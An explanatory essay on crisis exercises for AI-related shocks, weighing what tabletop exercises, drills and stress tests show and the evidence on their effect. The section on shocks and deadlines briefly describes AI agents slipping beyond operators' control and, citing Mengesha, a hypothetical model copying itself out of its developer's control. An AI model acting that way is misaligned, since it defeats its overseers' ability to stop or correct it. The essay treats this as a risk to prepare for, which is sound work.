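# Readiness exercises for AI-related shocks: what they teach institutions and where they fall short

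## What readiness exercises are and what AI-related shocks would demand

A readiness exercise is a planned rehearsal or test of how people, plans and systems would respond to a crisis. Hospitals rehearse for mass casualties, health ministries for epidemics, and banks for market crashes and cyberattacks. Some exercises take a morning in a meeting room, while others send people and vehicles into the field. Exercises are routine in parts of health care. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, requires hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months, a discussion exercise every year, and a major live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*).

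Some institutions now rehearse AI-related shocks, meaning sudden disruptions that AI causes, speeds up or spreads. The Bank of England will include a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) in its 2027 test of financial firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Many exercises are far more modest. The simplest to organise is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to a scenario without carrying it out.

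### A tabletop exercise from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry wants to prepare for criminals who use AI to attack hospitals. In a real attack, ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) struck the University of Mississippi Medical Center. Clinics closed across the state, phones and email went down, and staff had trouble reaching medical records, according to Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety*. That article does not link the attack to AI, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims* reports that attackers now use AI to write more convincing phishing emails and to scan networks for weaknesses in minutes.

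The ministry's organisers first choose an objective, which is to find out whether the ministry can decide, within an hour of the first report, if hospitals must disconnect from the national patient-records network and where ambulances should then go. "Prepare for cyberattacks" would be too broad, since no discussion could show whether the ministry had met it. The organisers put the objective into a short concept note for senior officials to sign. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Simulation Exercise Manual* (2017) recommends doing this a month or two before the exercise, and advises that with objectives "less is better".

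The organisers base the scenario on the objective. They write a story in which the ministry would have to make this decision, and attach questions to each stage. To choose the players, they work out who would act in a real attack. They invite the ministry's duty director and its lawyer, two hospital chief executives, the ambulance service, the national cybersecurity agency and the company that runs the records network. Nobody who helped write the story is a player. A facilitator leads the discussion, and evaluators take notes.

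On the day, the facilitator reads out the opening scenario, in which two hospitals report at 7.40 on a Monday in January that doctors cannot open patient records. The organisers then advance the story with injects, which are pieces of new information given to the players in forms such as emails, phone calls or mock news bulletins. The first inject is a message from a third hospital, whose help desk has just reset a password for a caller who sounded like the ministry's head of IT. Next, the cybersecurity agency warns that forty hospitals use the same remote-access software and that somebody is already scanning all of them. Then the ambulance service reports that four emergency departments have turned patients away and a fifth is full. After lunch, the facilitator moves the clock forward two days, when wards are running on paper and a laboratory has a growing backlog.

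After each inject, the players say what they would do. The facilitator keeps them to the objective and draws out the quiet ones, but does not supply answers. When the warning about the forty hospitals arrives in the ministry's exercise, the duty director says she would order them all off the network. The lawyer doubts she has the power. Both chief executives say they would have waited for her order. The records company says its engineers can reconnect only three hospitals a day, so the last would wait nearly two weeks. Different people in the room already knew these facts, but nobody had put them together.

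Immediately afterwards, the players hold a debrief to go over what went well, what did not and what to change. WHO would give it a third of the time and calls it the most important part of the exercise. The organisers then spend about a week writing the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the American method in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) and asks evaluators to look for root causes. For example, finding that the ministry's legal powers date from before hospitals shared a network is better than finding only that its decision took too long.

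The report leads to corrective actions, which are specific changes that each have an owner and a deadline. FEMA has the participating organisations agree on them at a meeting about the draft report, and wants every action to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Improve communication with hospitals" meets few of these criteria. A better action would be "By 31 March the legal director will issue a protocol that lets the duty director disconnect a hospital", because somebody can check in April whether the protocol was issued.

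### What each kind of exercise can observe

The ministry now knows what a dozen people said they would do, but not whether they would do it or how long it would take. WHO points out that players in a tabletop exercise tackle problems one at a time and use no operational systems.

In a live exercise, participants carry out the response, usually in real time. The smallest is a drill, which practises a single task and rarely lasts more than two hours. The ministry could, for example, ring all forty hospitals on a Sunday night and time the replies. A command-post exercise (WHO and FEMA call it a functional exercise) puts commanders under time pressure in their operations centres, while organisers simulate the movement of crews and supplies. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations send out real people and equipment. Exercises often combine these types. Exercise Socrates, held in Manchester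 in March 2017, combined a command-post exercise with a drill. Ambulance services used a new plan to share out 187 simulated casualties, and hospitals practised triage as the patient details came in. Skryabina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussion had missed.

Two other kinds of exercise focus less on people. A live technical test checks real or replica systems, for instance by simulating an attack or restoring data from a backup. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, for example, testers use intelligence about real attackers to probe financial firms. In a stress test, firms estimate or model how a prescribed shock would affect them. The shock may be a recession that causes losses on loans, or a disruption to payments that firms must show they could repair.

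| Kind of exercise | What evaluators observe | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | What people say they would do, and where they disagree | That they would do it in time, with equipment that works |
| Drill | One task, and how long it takes | That the task fits with everything around it |
| Command-post exercise | Decisions and messages under time pressure | That crews, beds and supplies would be where commanders expect them |
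| Full-scale exercise | People and equipment in action | That a staged event is enough like a real one in length, surprise and fear |
| Live technical test | Whether a defence holds or a backup restores | That testers behave like real attackers, and that any replica matches the original |
| Stress test | Firms' estimates of losses or recovery times | That the models are right and that other firms behave as assumed |

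Organisers can combine these formats. In Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise that a NATO centre in Tallinn has run since 2010, some teams defend an emulated computer network while others handle decisions and communication (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*). Organisers can also run most of the formats as joint exercises, in which several institutions face the same scenario and their responses can affect one another.

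### The shocks and their deadlines

Joint exercises matter because of systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system, such as finance or health care, stops working. When a hospital loses its records, the emergency is an ordinary one as long as nearby hospitals can take its patients, but it becomes systemic if the diverted patients fill those hospitals too.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes financial institutions as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and caring about survival on the remaining one. On that day they sell risky assets and call in loans. Prices fall, which gives every other institution a stronger reason to sell before it is too late. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to amplify the existing weaknesses behind such crises (heavy borrowing, the rush for safe assets, mutual mistrust) rather than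 add new ones.

AI could set off or worsen a spreading failure in at least five ways, which call for different decisions at different speeds. Most of the deadlines for these decisions are inferred from how the shock would work rather than from experience.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the pressing decision is whether to disconnect a hospital's systems. Disconnecting them is certain to disrupt care, while leaving them connected may do more harm or none. If attackers can scan a network in minutes, the ministry's one-hour target is lenient. Once the systems are down, the ministry also has limited time to decide whether to move patients elsewhere. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Black Book of 284 buyers of cybersecurity for European hospitals. Of these, 59% were confident that their hospitals could operate safely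 for 24 hours without electronic records, 32% for 48 hours and only 14% for 72. These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that the ministry would have a day or two to decide.

Institutions must also decide, before any attack, how quickly to install software fixes. Models that can write code, use tools and recover from errors over long tasks are also better at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*. UK Finance (2026), a trade body for banks, concludes from the central bank's analysis that firms may have less time to deal with such flaws. But frequent updates can themselves disrupt services, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), which draws on the same analysis.

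A shared AI model or provider can fail without being attacked. In November 2026 a fault at Microsoft left hundreds of British hospitals and GP surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). Microsoft blamed an internal technical and network-capacity problem, so this was not an AI failure, but an AI model that many organisations rent from one supplier could fail in the same way. Each organisation would have to decide within hours whether to wait or switch to other software or paper, without knowing how long the fault would last. It would be harder to respond to a model that kept running but gave wrong answers, because somebody would have to notice the errors before anyone could decide to stop using it, and that might take days.

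AI trading agents that sell together would probably leave institutions the least time to respond. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Their case is theoretical, since in July 2024 they knew of no notable crisis that AI had caused, and they reasoned from crashes they blame on older trading programs, including that of 19 October 1987. The Bank of England has since planned tests of whether AI agents "herd", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If they do, an exchange or regulator must decide whether to halt trading, and a central bank must decide whether to lend. A committee that needs an afternoon to convene would be too slow, so someone must already have the authority to make these decisions.

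A sharp fall in AI-related assets could also start in the same markets if investors stop believing in the profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) names the concentration of markets in a few companies, investors following the same trend, and borrowed money as factors that could deepen the fall. In the Bank's hypothetical case, a sharp correction could cost the UK up to 2.2 percentage points of GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Within hours or days, a central bank may have to decide whether to lend into markets that have seized up. Over the following weeks, regulators must decide whether to let banks run down the capital they hold in reserve, so that they keep lending to households and firms.

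Loss of control over AI agents is the least familiar of these shocks. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human intervention, and its operators have lost control when they can no longer reliably stop or correct it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 while arguing for new rules that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic, Cyprus Mail reports. If she is right, nobody might be watching when an agent goes wrong. The operators would have to decide whether to shut down one agent or every agent built on the same model, along with the services that depend on them. If the agent can move money, they might have only minutes to decide.

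These speeds affect which type of exercise is suitable. A tabletop exercise can show whether people know who decides, but because it jumps ahead in time, an institution needs a live exercise to learn whether that person can decide in ten minutes.

### Four purposes

An exercise needs a clear purpose. It may be meant to train people, test a plan, discover unknown problems or reassure outsiders. WHO's list of the benefits of exercises covers all four, from familiarising staff with new functions to gaining public trust. One exercise can serve several of these purposes, but they favour different designs, and the same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another.

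If the ministry wants to train its duty directors, it should show them the plan beforehand, choose a scenario that the plan fits, and repeat it until they know their roles. The most important result is then transfer, which means that people apply what they learned in an exercise during a real event.

To test the plan, the organisers must set a standard in advance. FEMA's targets specify a task, a size and a time limit. The ministry's target might be to redirect emergency patients from six hospitals within two hours. The players should already know their roles, because otherwise a failure may reflect their lack of training rather than a fault in the plan. WHO therefore wants training to come first, and says that exercises should judge procedures rather than individual responders.

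Exercises meant to discover problems need looser designs, because nobody can write a target for a problem nobody has thought of. Such designs seem to be uncommon. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on tabletop exercises in computing, and of the eight that described the format well enough, seven used a plain series of injects. The same review cites an argument for the opposite approach, in which players bring their own unsolved problems and work on them together. A ministry looking for hidden weaknesses would invite the engineer who knows which hospitals still run old software, and keep the discussion open-ended. Uncovering five unwelcome surprises would be a good result for that exercise, but a bad one for a test of the plan.

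One purpose of an exercise can be to reassure people who do not take part, such as patients, investors and parliament. In July 2026, for instance, the Bank of England cited past stress tests as showing that British banks could absorb a severe energy price shock and go on lending. Such a statement is credible only if the test could have come out badly. But an organiser who has to reassure the public has a motive to pick a scenario that the institution will handle well, and players who expect publicity have a motive to hide what they do not know. FEMA wants players in a tabletop exercise to make their decisions in a "no-fault environment", which is hard to maintain if a press conference follows the same day.

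Suppose the ministry repeats its exercise a year later and the players handle it easily. That is fair evidence that they know the plan, weaker evidence that the plan would work against a different kind of attack, and almost no evidence about weaknesses that nobody wrote into the scenario. If a minister then cites the result to announce that the country's hospitals are ready for AI-enabled attacks, the minister is claiming more than the exercise could show.

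## Three views of what exercises achieve

People who run or study exercises would disagree about what the ministry gained from its exercise. An emergency planner would say the ministry now has a duty director who knows her job in a crisis. A designer of wargames (exercises in which players make decisions and rules determine the consequences) would say the ministry has found a gap in its legal powers and should claim no more than that. A sociologist of disasters might fear that the minister's announcement has made hospitals less safe, because people who think they are ready may stop preparing.

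The three views are the readiness view, the discovery view and the substitution view, which is named for the worry that an exercise can substitute for real preparation. Many people hold more than one. For instance, Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2018) advises emergency services and councils to run exercises both to let staff practise their roles and validate their plans and to explore new risks and specific gaps.

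### Practice builds readiness

In the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), British officials tell planners that they cannot consider preparations reliable until they have exercised them and shown that they work. The case in the UK government's *Why exercise your disaster response* is broader: exercises inform and motivate staff, give them confidence, and bring together people who may have to respond side by side. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

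1. In a crisis, people have little time to read a plan, learn a role or find out whom to call, so they rely on what they already know.
2. In an exercise, they use the plan, perform the role and meet the people they would have to work with.
3. They remember what they learned until a crisis comes, and the crisis is similar enough for them to use it.
4. They therefore respond faster and make fewer mistakes than they would have made without the exercise.

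The argument depends most on step 3, which is transfer. People forget, change jobs and meet crises that differ from the one they practised.

Past disasters support the claim that people need to know the plan in advance. The emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide writes in *Disaster Response* that Dennis Sullivan, San Francisco's fire chief in 1906, had worked out how to fight a great fire if the water supply failed, but had apparently told nobody. When the earthquake struck, falling chimneys critically injured him, and he died three days later. In 1979, police in Mississauga, Ontario, helped evacuate 220,000 people after a derailed train leaked chlorine. Auf der Heide credits the force's planning, training and experience, and notes that its officers knew the plan because they had to learn it for their promotion exams.

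That detail weakens Mississauga as evidence for exercises, since the officers learned their plan through an exam. Staff can also make personal contacts without an exercise. Auf der Heide reports that agencies work together more smoothly in a disaster when their staff have already met, but he credits the meetings at which they write a plan together. The ministry's duty director could have met the records company's engineers over lunch, though supporters of exercises can reply that she would probably not have asked them how many hospitals they could reconnect in a day.

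Financial authorities appear to rely on a version of the readiness view that depends less on participants' memory. If a stress test shows that a bank would run short of capital, the bank can raise more, and if testers break into a firm's systems, the firm can repair them. These fixes leave the institution readier even if everyone who took part later leaves. The Bank of England's plan to include frontier AI in its 2027 test applies this approach to a new kind of shock.

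*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the case for preparing for AI-related shocks in particular. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies in which they promise extra safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. The policies set clear triggers, name the people who decide, and commit the companies to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. Almost all of these measures concern what a single company does to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that prevention will sometimes fail, even if it is 99% reliable, and that nobody has agreed what should happen when it does.

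One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how serious the danger is. The developer, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and regulators would all have to act, and none has authority over all the others. In Mengesha's account, they would be discussing the problem for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

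Mengesha thinks this gap will not close by itself. A company that prepares for failure must accept slower development or keep staff on standby, while everyone shares the benefit. It also loses bargaining power if it tells regulators and competitors exactly when it would act. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players could avert a shared catastrophe by contributing enough money, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was needed.

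Other dangerous fields have dealt with part of this problem by settling procedures in advance. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying incidents, so they do not have to argue over terms during an emergency. International health rules require countries to report outbreaks within a set time. But people took decades to develop these arrangements and improved them after things went wrong. Mengesha doubts that AI will allow the same slow learning, because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter.

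The paper's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and companies and agencies would file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the answers. In the hospital case, the ministry would have reported that it would disconnect forty hospitals, and the records company that it could reconnect three a day. An official could have spotted the problem by comparing the two filings, without running an exercise. Mengesha still includes regular tabletop exercises in the smallest workable version of the registry.

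This is a strong argument that institutions need to prepare together, but a weaker one that exercises would prepare them, because Mengesha reasons from incentives and other fields and offers no evidence that tabletop exercises improve coordination. Supporters of the substitution view would welcome the paper's warning that companies may file responses they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, and that participants may gain false confidence if they treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

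### Exercises reveal what institutions lack

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1987 that war games are useful because a person, however rigorous his analysis, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020). Other people can think of what he missed. The ministry's duty director would never have listed slow reconnection, and the records company had no reason to mention it until she proposed to disconnect everyone.

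The discovery view starts from this limit on what any one person can foresee. A scenario forces players to make decisions they could otherwise postpone. A player who cannot make one learns that she lacks a power, a fact or a contact, and her institution can try to get it before a crisis. The argument does not depend on transfer, because a written note of the gap is useful even if the players forget the exercise. It depends most on the gap being real, rather than a product of the script or of who was in the room.

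Some findings are easy to check. The ministry's lawyer can look up whether the duty director has the power to disconnect a hospital, and the records company can time a reconnection. But the organisers made up the simultaneous scan of all forty hospitals, so nobody can check whether criminals would do it. An exercise is therefore a better guide to the institution than to its attackers or their technology, which may be why defenders of exercises stress powers, facts and contacts.

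Wargamers have long acknowledged these limits. RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) warns that wargames explore possible scenarios and "do not predict the future". RAND, an American research organisation that ran exercises about AI in Europe in 2026, did much of the early work on crisis games during the Cold War. In 1964 Schelling and two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, circulated drafts debating the strengths and weaknesses of such games. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

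The same blog post explains why Cold War crises suited the method. Two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the organisers could invent every other country's moves. The most senior leaders would also have made the decisions themselves. An AI-related shock may be harder to stage. If a model shared by hundreds of firms begins to fail, there may be no adversary, and the outcome will depend on what all those firms do. The organisers would have to invent most of that behaviour, and players cannot discover anything from invented behaviour.

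In 1962, RAND staff played a game called SAFE six times, planning American and Soviet forces ten years ahead. RAND later compared the results with the forces the two countries actually built, in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975). Unforeseen changes in policy and technology were among the main reasons for the differences. RAND had played the games for orientation, not as forecasts, so it did not count these differences as a failure. SAFE was also a budgeting game without role-play, and only loosely resembles a crisis exercise. But the comparison shows that reading a game as a prediction can mislead, and unforeseen technology is at least as great a problem for scenarios about AI.

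In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, points out that history, experience and analysis each have their own rules for separating error from truth. Rubel calls for serious study of the kind of knowledge that games produce. The college also worked with CNA, a military research organisation, on *Wargame Pathologies*, which began as a discussion of the misuse of games and became a catalogue of the ways a professional wargame can fail. It includes questions for designers to ask about each part of a game.

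*Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, written by game designers, also advises sponsors to learn from games rather than try to prove things with them. Games about the future often involve weapons or opponents that do not yet exist, so there are no data to check the results against. The same applies to a scenario about next year's AI models.

A good game can also mislead people who apply it to the wrong question. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that analysts should be wary of using combat games to study how to prevent a war, because the political question requires different information from the military one. The health ministry would make a similar mistake if it concluded from its smooth second exercise that criminals would not attack its hospitals.

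One remedy is to treat a finding as the start of an investigation. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks suggests that when an opponent in a game makes a surprising but successful move, analysts should look for signs of it in the real opponent's doctrine and past behaviour. It cites RAND's games about defending the Baltic states, where RAND first compared games with different players and conditions to understand the problem, and more detailed studies of specific capabilities followed. The article also repeats the wargaming expert Peter Perla's complaint that people have often "oversold" and "abused" wargames, and warns that a new fashion for them could let bad games drive out good ones.

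Emergency planners accept much of this. The Cabinet Office also tells them that exercises are not meant to predict the future exactly, and that if an exercise shows a plan to be perfect, they have probably wasted a chance to test something else. *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises*, by Zwarts and Palicka of RAND Europe, argues that governments should game deepfake terrorism and financial manipulation both to uncover gaps and to rehearse a collective response. The two views conflict mainly when an exercise goes smoothly, because a planner who wanted to find problems has learned very little.

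### Exercises can take the place of preparation

After an Exxon tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the sociologist Lee Clarke went to study the response. He found that the town of Valdez, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, but Clarke recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that he told a former oil worker they read like "fantasy documents".

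The industry claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons in two months. For every 4,000 barrels spilled, its planners assumed that 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse and 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100. The industry would therefore recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5% of the oil. Clarke, writing while BP's well was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, counted a recovery of 20% as a success and said no response on open water had ever achieved it. The planners had taken their assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where cleaning up is possible. Regulators approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

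Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) covers the oil plans along with plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war and for evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke argues that when an organisation does something dangerous and could not control the worst outcome, regulators, courts, protesters and the public demand assurance that it could. The organisation has no experience of that outcome, so its experts look for something familiar that seems similar. An electricity company that has restored power after many storms, for example, plans for a nuclear accident in the same way. The resulting document makes an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. Everyone relaxes, perhaps including the people who wrote it, and the organisation ends up less prepared than if it had admitted what it could not do.

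The argument depends most on that last step, as Guillén (2001) noticed in a largely admiring review. At some points in the book, Clarke seems to think that fantasy documents have no effect on how organisations work. Towards the end, he argues that they make organisations less vigilant, less willing to learn and less careful about prevention. The difference matters because documents that have no effect are merely wasteful, while ones that change behaviour in these ways are dangerous. Guillén suspected that they are dangerous, but wanted clearer and better support. Ideally, somebody would compare organisations that have such plans with similar ones that do not. Guillén also stressed that Clarke does not dismiss planning altogether and describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the damage.

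An AI exercise could repeat the oil planners' mistake. Suppose the ministry's organisers knew how long two hospitals had taken to recover from ordinary ransomware, and used the same recovery time for an AI-enabled attack on forty. That time could be too short, even though it came from a real event and would make the scenario look well researched. Two hospitals can borrow engineers and send patients to their neighbours, which may be impossible when forty hospitals need the same engineers and their neighbours have no room.

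Auf der Heide makes a more practical complaint about what he calls the "paper plan syndrome", the belief that an organisation is prepared once it has a written plan. He argues that a plan gives only an illusion of preparedness if nobody trains with it, its users do not accept it, it lacks the necessary resources, or it rests on false assumptions about how people behave. His best evidence comes from the Disaster Research Center, an American university institute, which studied 29 mass-casualty disasters in the 1970s. In most of them, responders largely did not follow the plan. They followed the communications plan in only 21% of the disasters, and moved casualties as planned in fewer than half.

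His examples suggest why. One hospital's plan sent all victims to wards four floors up, served by two slow lifts. An administrator read the plan after the alarm came and abandoned it at once. An emergency coordinator kept a three-inch-thick "compliance plan", as she called it, on her shelf and the real plan, a thin handbook, in a drawer. These cases show that organisations write plans they will not use, but they don't show that the plans did harm, because the administrator improvised and the coordinator had a better plan ready.

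Neither author opposes exercises. Auf der Heide recommends training and drills, and thought it unfortunate that 83% of American local governments had disaster plans but only 52% tested them. Clarke blames regulators for not demanding realistic tests. Their arguments count against exercises only if an exercise can itself become a kind of paper plan, which people stage because it reassures them. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, comes close to this position. It compares preparedness to a mythical rite in which players act out an inevitable future and suppress the possible consequences of unexpected events. This interpretation would be hard to test.

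A case in Auf der Heide's book is easier to judge. Before January 1982, the fire department and the transit authority in Washington had held three disaster drills together, including one in which they evacuated 292 passengers from the subway. Suburban fire crews, the city's police and the area's hospitals took no part. On 13 January, an airliner crashed into the Potomac River and a subway train derailed. Federal investigators found that the city and its suburbs had no area-wide plan for responding together, a gap the drills had not addressed. The drills may also have made the gap seem less urgent, as the substitution view would predict, but Auf der Heide gives no evidence of that.

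Practitioners answer the substitution view by arguing that exercises are the remedy for plans that exist only on paper. The UK government's *Exercise guidance good practice* gives the danger of false confidence in a written plan as a reason to exercise. A planner writing in Government Technology, a magazine for American public officials, concedes more to the critics, saying that bad planning perpetuates "a fantasy world" and makes the response slower and more rigid. But the planner calls good planning "desperately important" because it improves coordination and the flow of information.

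This answer works well for written plans, though an exercise can expose an unrealistic assumption only if it tests that assumption. If regulators in Alaska had made crews launch their skimmers in rough water, they could have seen whether the skimmers collected anything close to a quarter of the oil. A tabletop exercise might have made matters worse. The facilitator would have announced that skimmers had collected 1,000 barrels, the players would have moved on to discussing the shoreline, and everyone in the room would have seemed to accept the figure.

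Practitioners such as OSRL, a company that responds to oil spills, also acknowledge that there is little good evidence on what makes an exercise effective, and that the same weaknesses keep appearing in real incidents despite exercises. Those incidents might have gone worse without the exercises, but the recurring weaknesses suggest caution about declaring an institution ready. Another reason for caution is that some banks have passed stress tests shortly before they needed rescue.

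### Where the views part

The three views part on five questions, most of which evidence can help to answer.

1. **Does taking part improve the response to a real event?** The readiness view largely depends on it. An exercise could still be a good instrument of discovery if its players forgot everything.
2. **Do institutions fix what exercises find?** If they do not, discoveries have little practical value, and an institution can point to its exercise as a sign of progress while the gap remains.
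3. **Can joint exercises expose failures that no single institution would see?** Mengesha's proposal assumes that they can. The Washington drills suggest that much depends on who takes part.
4. **Can a scenario anticipate a fast-moving technology?** People who want to build readiness need the real event to resemble the one they practised. Those who want discoveries need only a scenario that raises the right decisions, while Clarke's work gives reason to fear that organisers will borrow from the last familiar crisis.
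5. **Does a good performance justify confidence?** Emergency planners treat it as some evidence of readiness, and wargamers warn against using a game as proof. For those who hold the substitution view, the confidence is itself the danger.

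## Does taking part improve the response to a real event?

If the readiness view is right, rehearsing an attack will help the health ministry's duty director handle a real one. To test this, researchers would ideally choose half of a large group of similar ministries at random to hold an exercise, then compare how both halves handled the same attack. They can't run that test because major emergencies are rare and no two are alike. Instead, they measure what they can observe sooner, such as whether participants liked an exercise or what they remember from it. Some of these measures are much better evidence than others of how people would respond to a real event.

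### Four levels of evidence

Researchers often sort the effects of an exercise into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Donald Kirkpatrick published this scheme in 1959 for judging training programmes. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, applied it to tabletop exercises about incidents such as bombings and bus crashes. They found 13 studies from nine countries, and most of the studies measured effects at more than one level.

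| Level | What it covers | Example from the health ministry | Studies that measured it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants valued the exercise | The duty director calls it a useful day | 10 |
| Learning | Knowledge, skills or confidence gained | She knows who may disconnect a hospital | 10 |
| Behaviour | What participants do differently in their real work | In an attack, she gives the order within the hour | 2 |
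| Results | What changes for the organisation or the people it serves | Patients reach hospitals that can treat them | 3 |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The duty director could enjoy the exercise without learning anything, or learn the procedure but still freeze when the attack came. Eight of the studies also scored people's performance during the exercise, such as how accurately they sorted casualties by urgency (triage). Prashanth and colleagues put these scores in a separate category, between learning and behaviour, because people who do well in a simulation may not do well in an emergency. Only one study tested participants' memory after a delay, and the delay was a week.

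Only three studies provide evidence at the two highest levels. One found that participants in a Swedish disaster medicine course later took on roles such as coordinating their department's preparedness. Another followed American hospitals for two years after an exercise about a school bus crash. The third, Skryabina and colleagues' study of the Manchester Arena bombing, is the only one of the 13 that examined a real emergency.

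Other reviews found similar gaps. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Most relied on participants' feedback or the designers' own reflections, and only six gave enough detail to meet more than half of the items on a quality checklist. Chambers and colleagues were looking for advice on design and did not test whether exercises work, but they describe the effect on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, covered 29 papers and found no evidence of a long-term benefit to public health preparedness, because research was lacking rather than because studies had shown exercises to fail.

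*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes a larger set of 31 exercises, which RAND researchers ran with American health departments between 2003 and 2006. The exercises covered threats such as smallpox, plague and pandemic flu, and nearly every department struggled with the same tasks. Officials had no reliable way to reach doctors outside hospitals, hesitated over when to set up a formal command structure, and had only vague plans for staffing extra beds.

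Dausey and colleagues at RAND were struck by how much better the later departments performed. By the end of the period, participating hospitals had explicit plans for discharging patients who were less ill. But no department took part twice, so the researchers never saw one improve after an exercise. The federal government was also paying departments to prepare during those years, and better-prepared departments may have joined later, though the researchers doubt this. They also changed the exercises over time and had no agreed standard of good performance. Their work shows that tabletop exercises can reveal shared weaknesses, but it can't show that taking part fixes them.

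### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 March 2017, 108 health service staff, mostly commanders, met in Manchester for a tabletop exercise called Elsa. The scenario involved about 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents. The live exercise, Socrates, followed a week later and simulated a suicide bombing and a gun attack at Manchester Airport. Both exercises used a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

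On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked Manchester Arena as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving. He killed 22 people, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The health service was still refining the new plan, but used it that night.

Skryabina and colleagues saw a rare chance to study a real response soon after an exercise. Between August and December 2017, they ran an online survey of health staff who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks in Manchester and London. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester. Thirty-six of those who replied had taken part in a recent exercise, three of them in London. The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had responded in Manchester, 13 of whom had attended Elsa, Socrates or both.

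The survey gives the readiness view only limited support. Exercise participants rated their personal training at 3.61 on average, while other staff rated theirs at 3.06 (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). This was the only statistically significant difference among the 18 comparisons in the same table. Participants rated their own response to the event at 4.06, and other staff rated theirs at 3.94. Almost everyone in both groups said their main role had been clear. Participants gave slightly lower ratings than other staff for communication inside their organisation and for dealing with the public.

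With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The training result is probably not due to chance, since it also meets a threshold 18 times stricter. But it reflects people's own sense of how well trained they were, and people can feel prepared when they are not.

Answers about the emergency plan followed a similar pattern. In both groups, 79% said they had followed the plan. Exercise participants were more likely to have practised it in the past three years (89% against 46%). More of them also said that the response had revealed limitations in the plan (86% against 64%) and that they understood how to address them (89% against 62%). This fits the discovery view, because working through a plan may make its faults easier to spot.

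The exercises may have helped even though participants and their colleagues had similar ratings. If the exercises improved a plan that everyone used, they would have helped staff who never attended. Participants could also have helped the colleagues they worked with. One doctor recalled that consultants who had missed the exercises were glad to work beside somebody who knew what to do. Comparing participants with their colleagues would miss both effects. A survey of 86 people could also miss a modest difference, and the researchers suspect that their rating scale was too coarse to distinguish between experienced staff.

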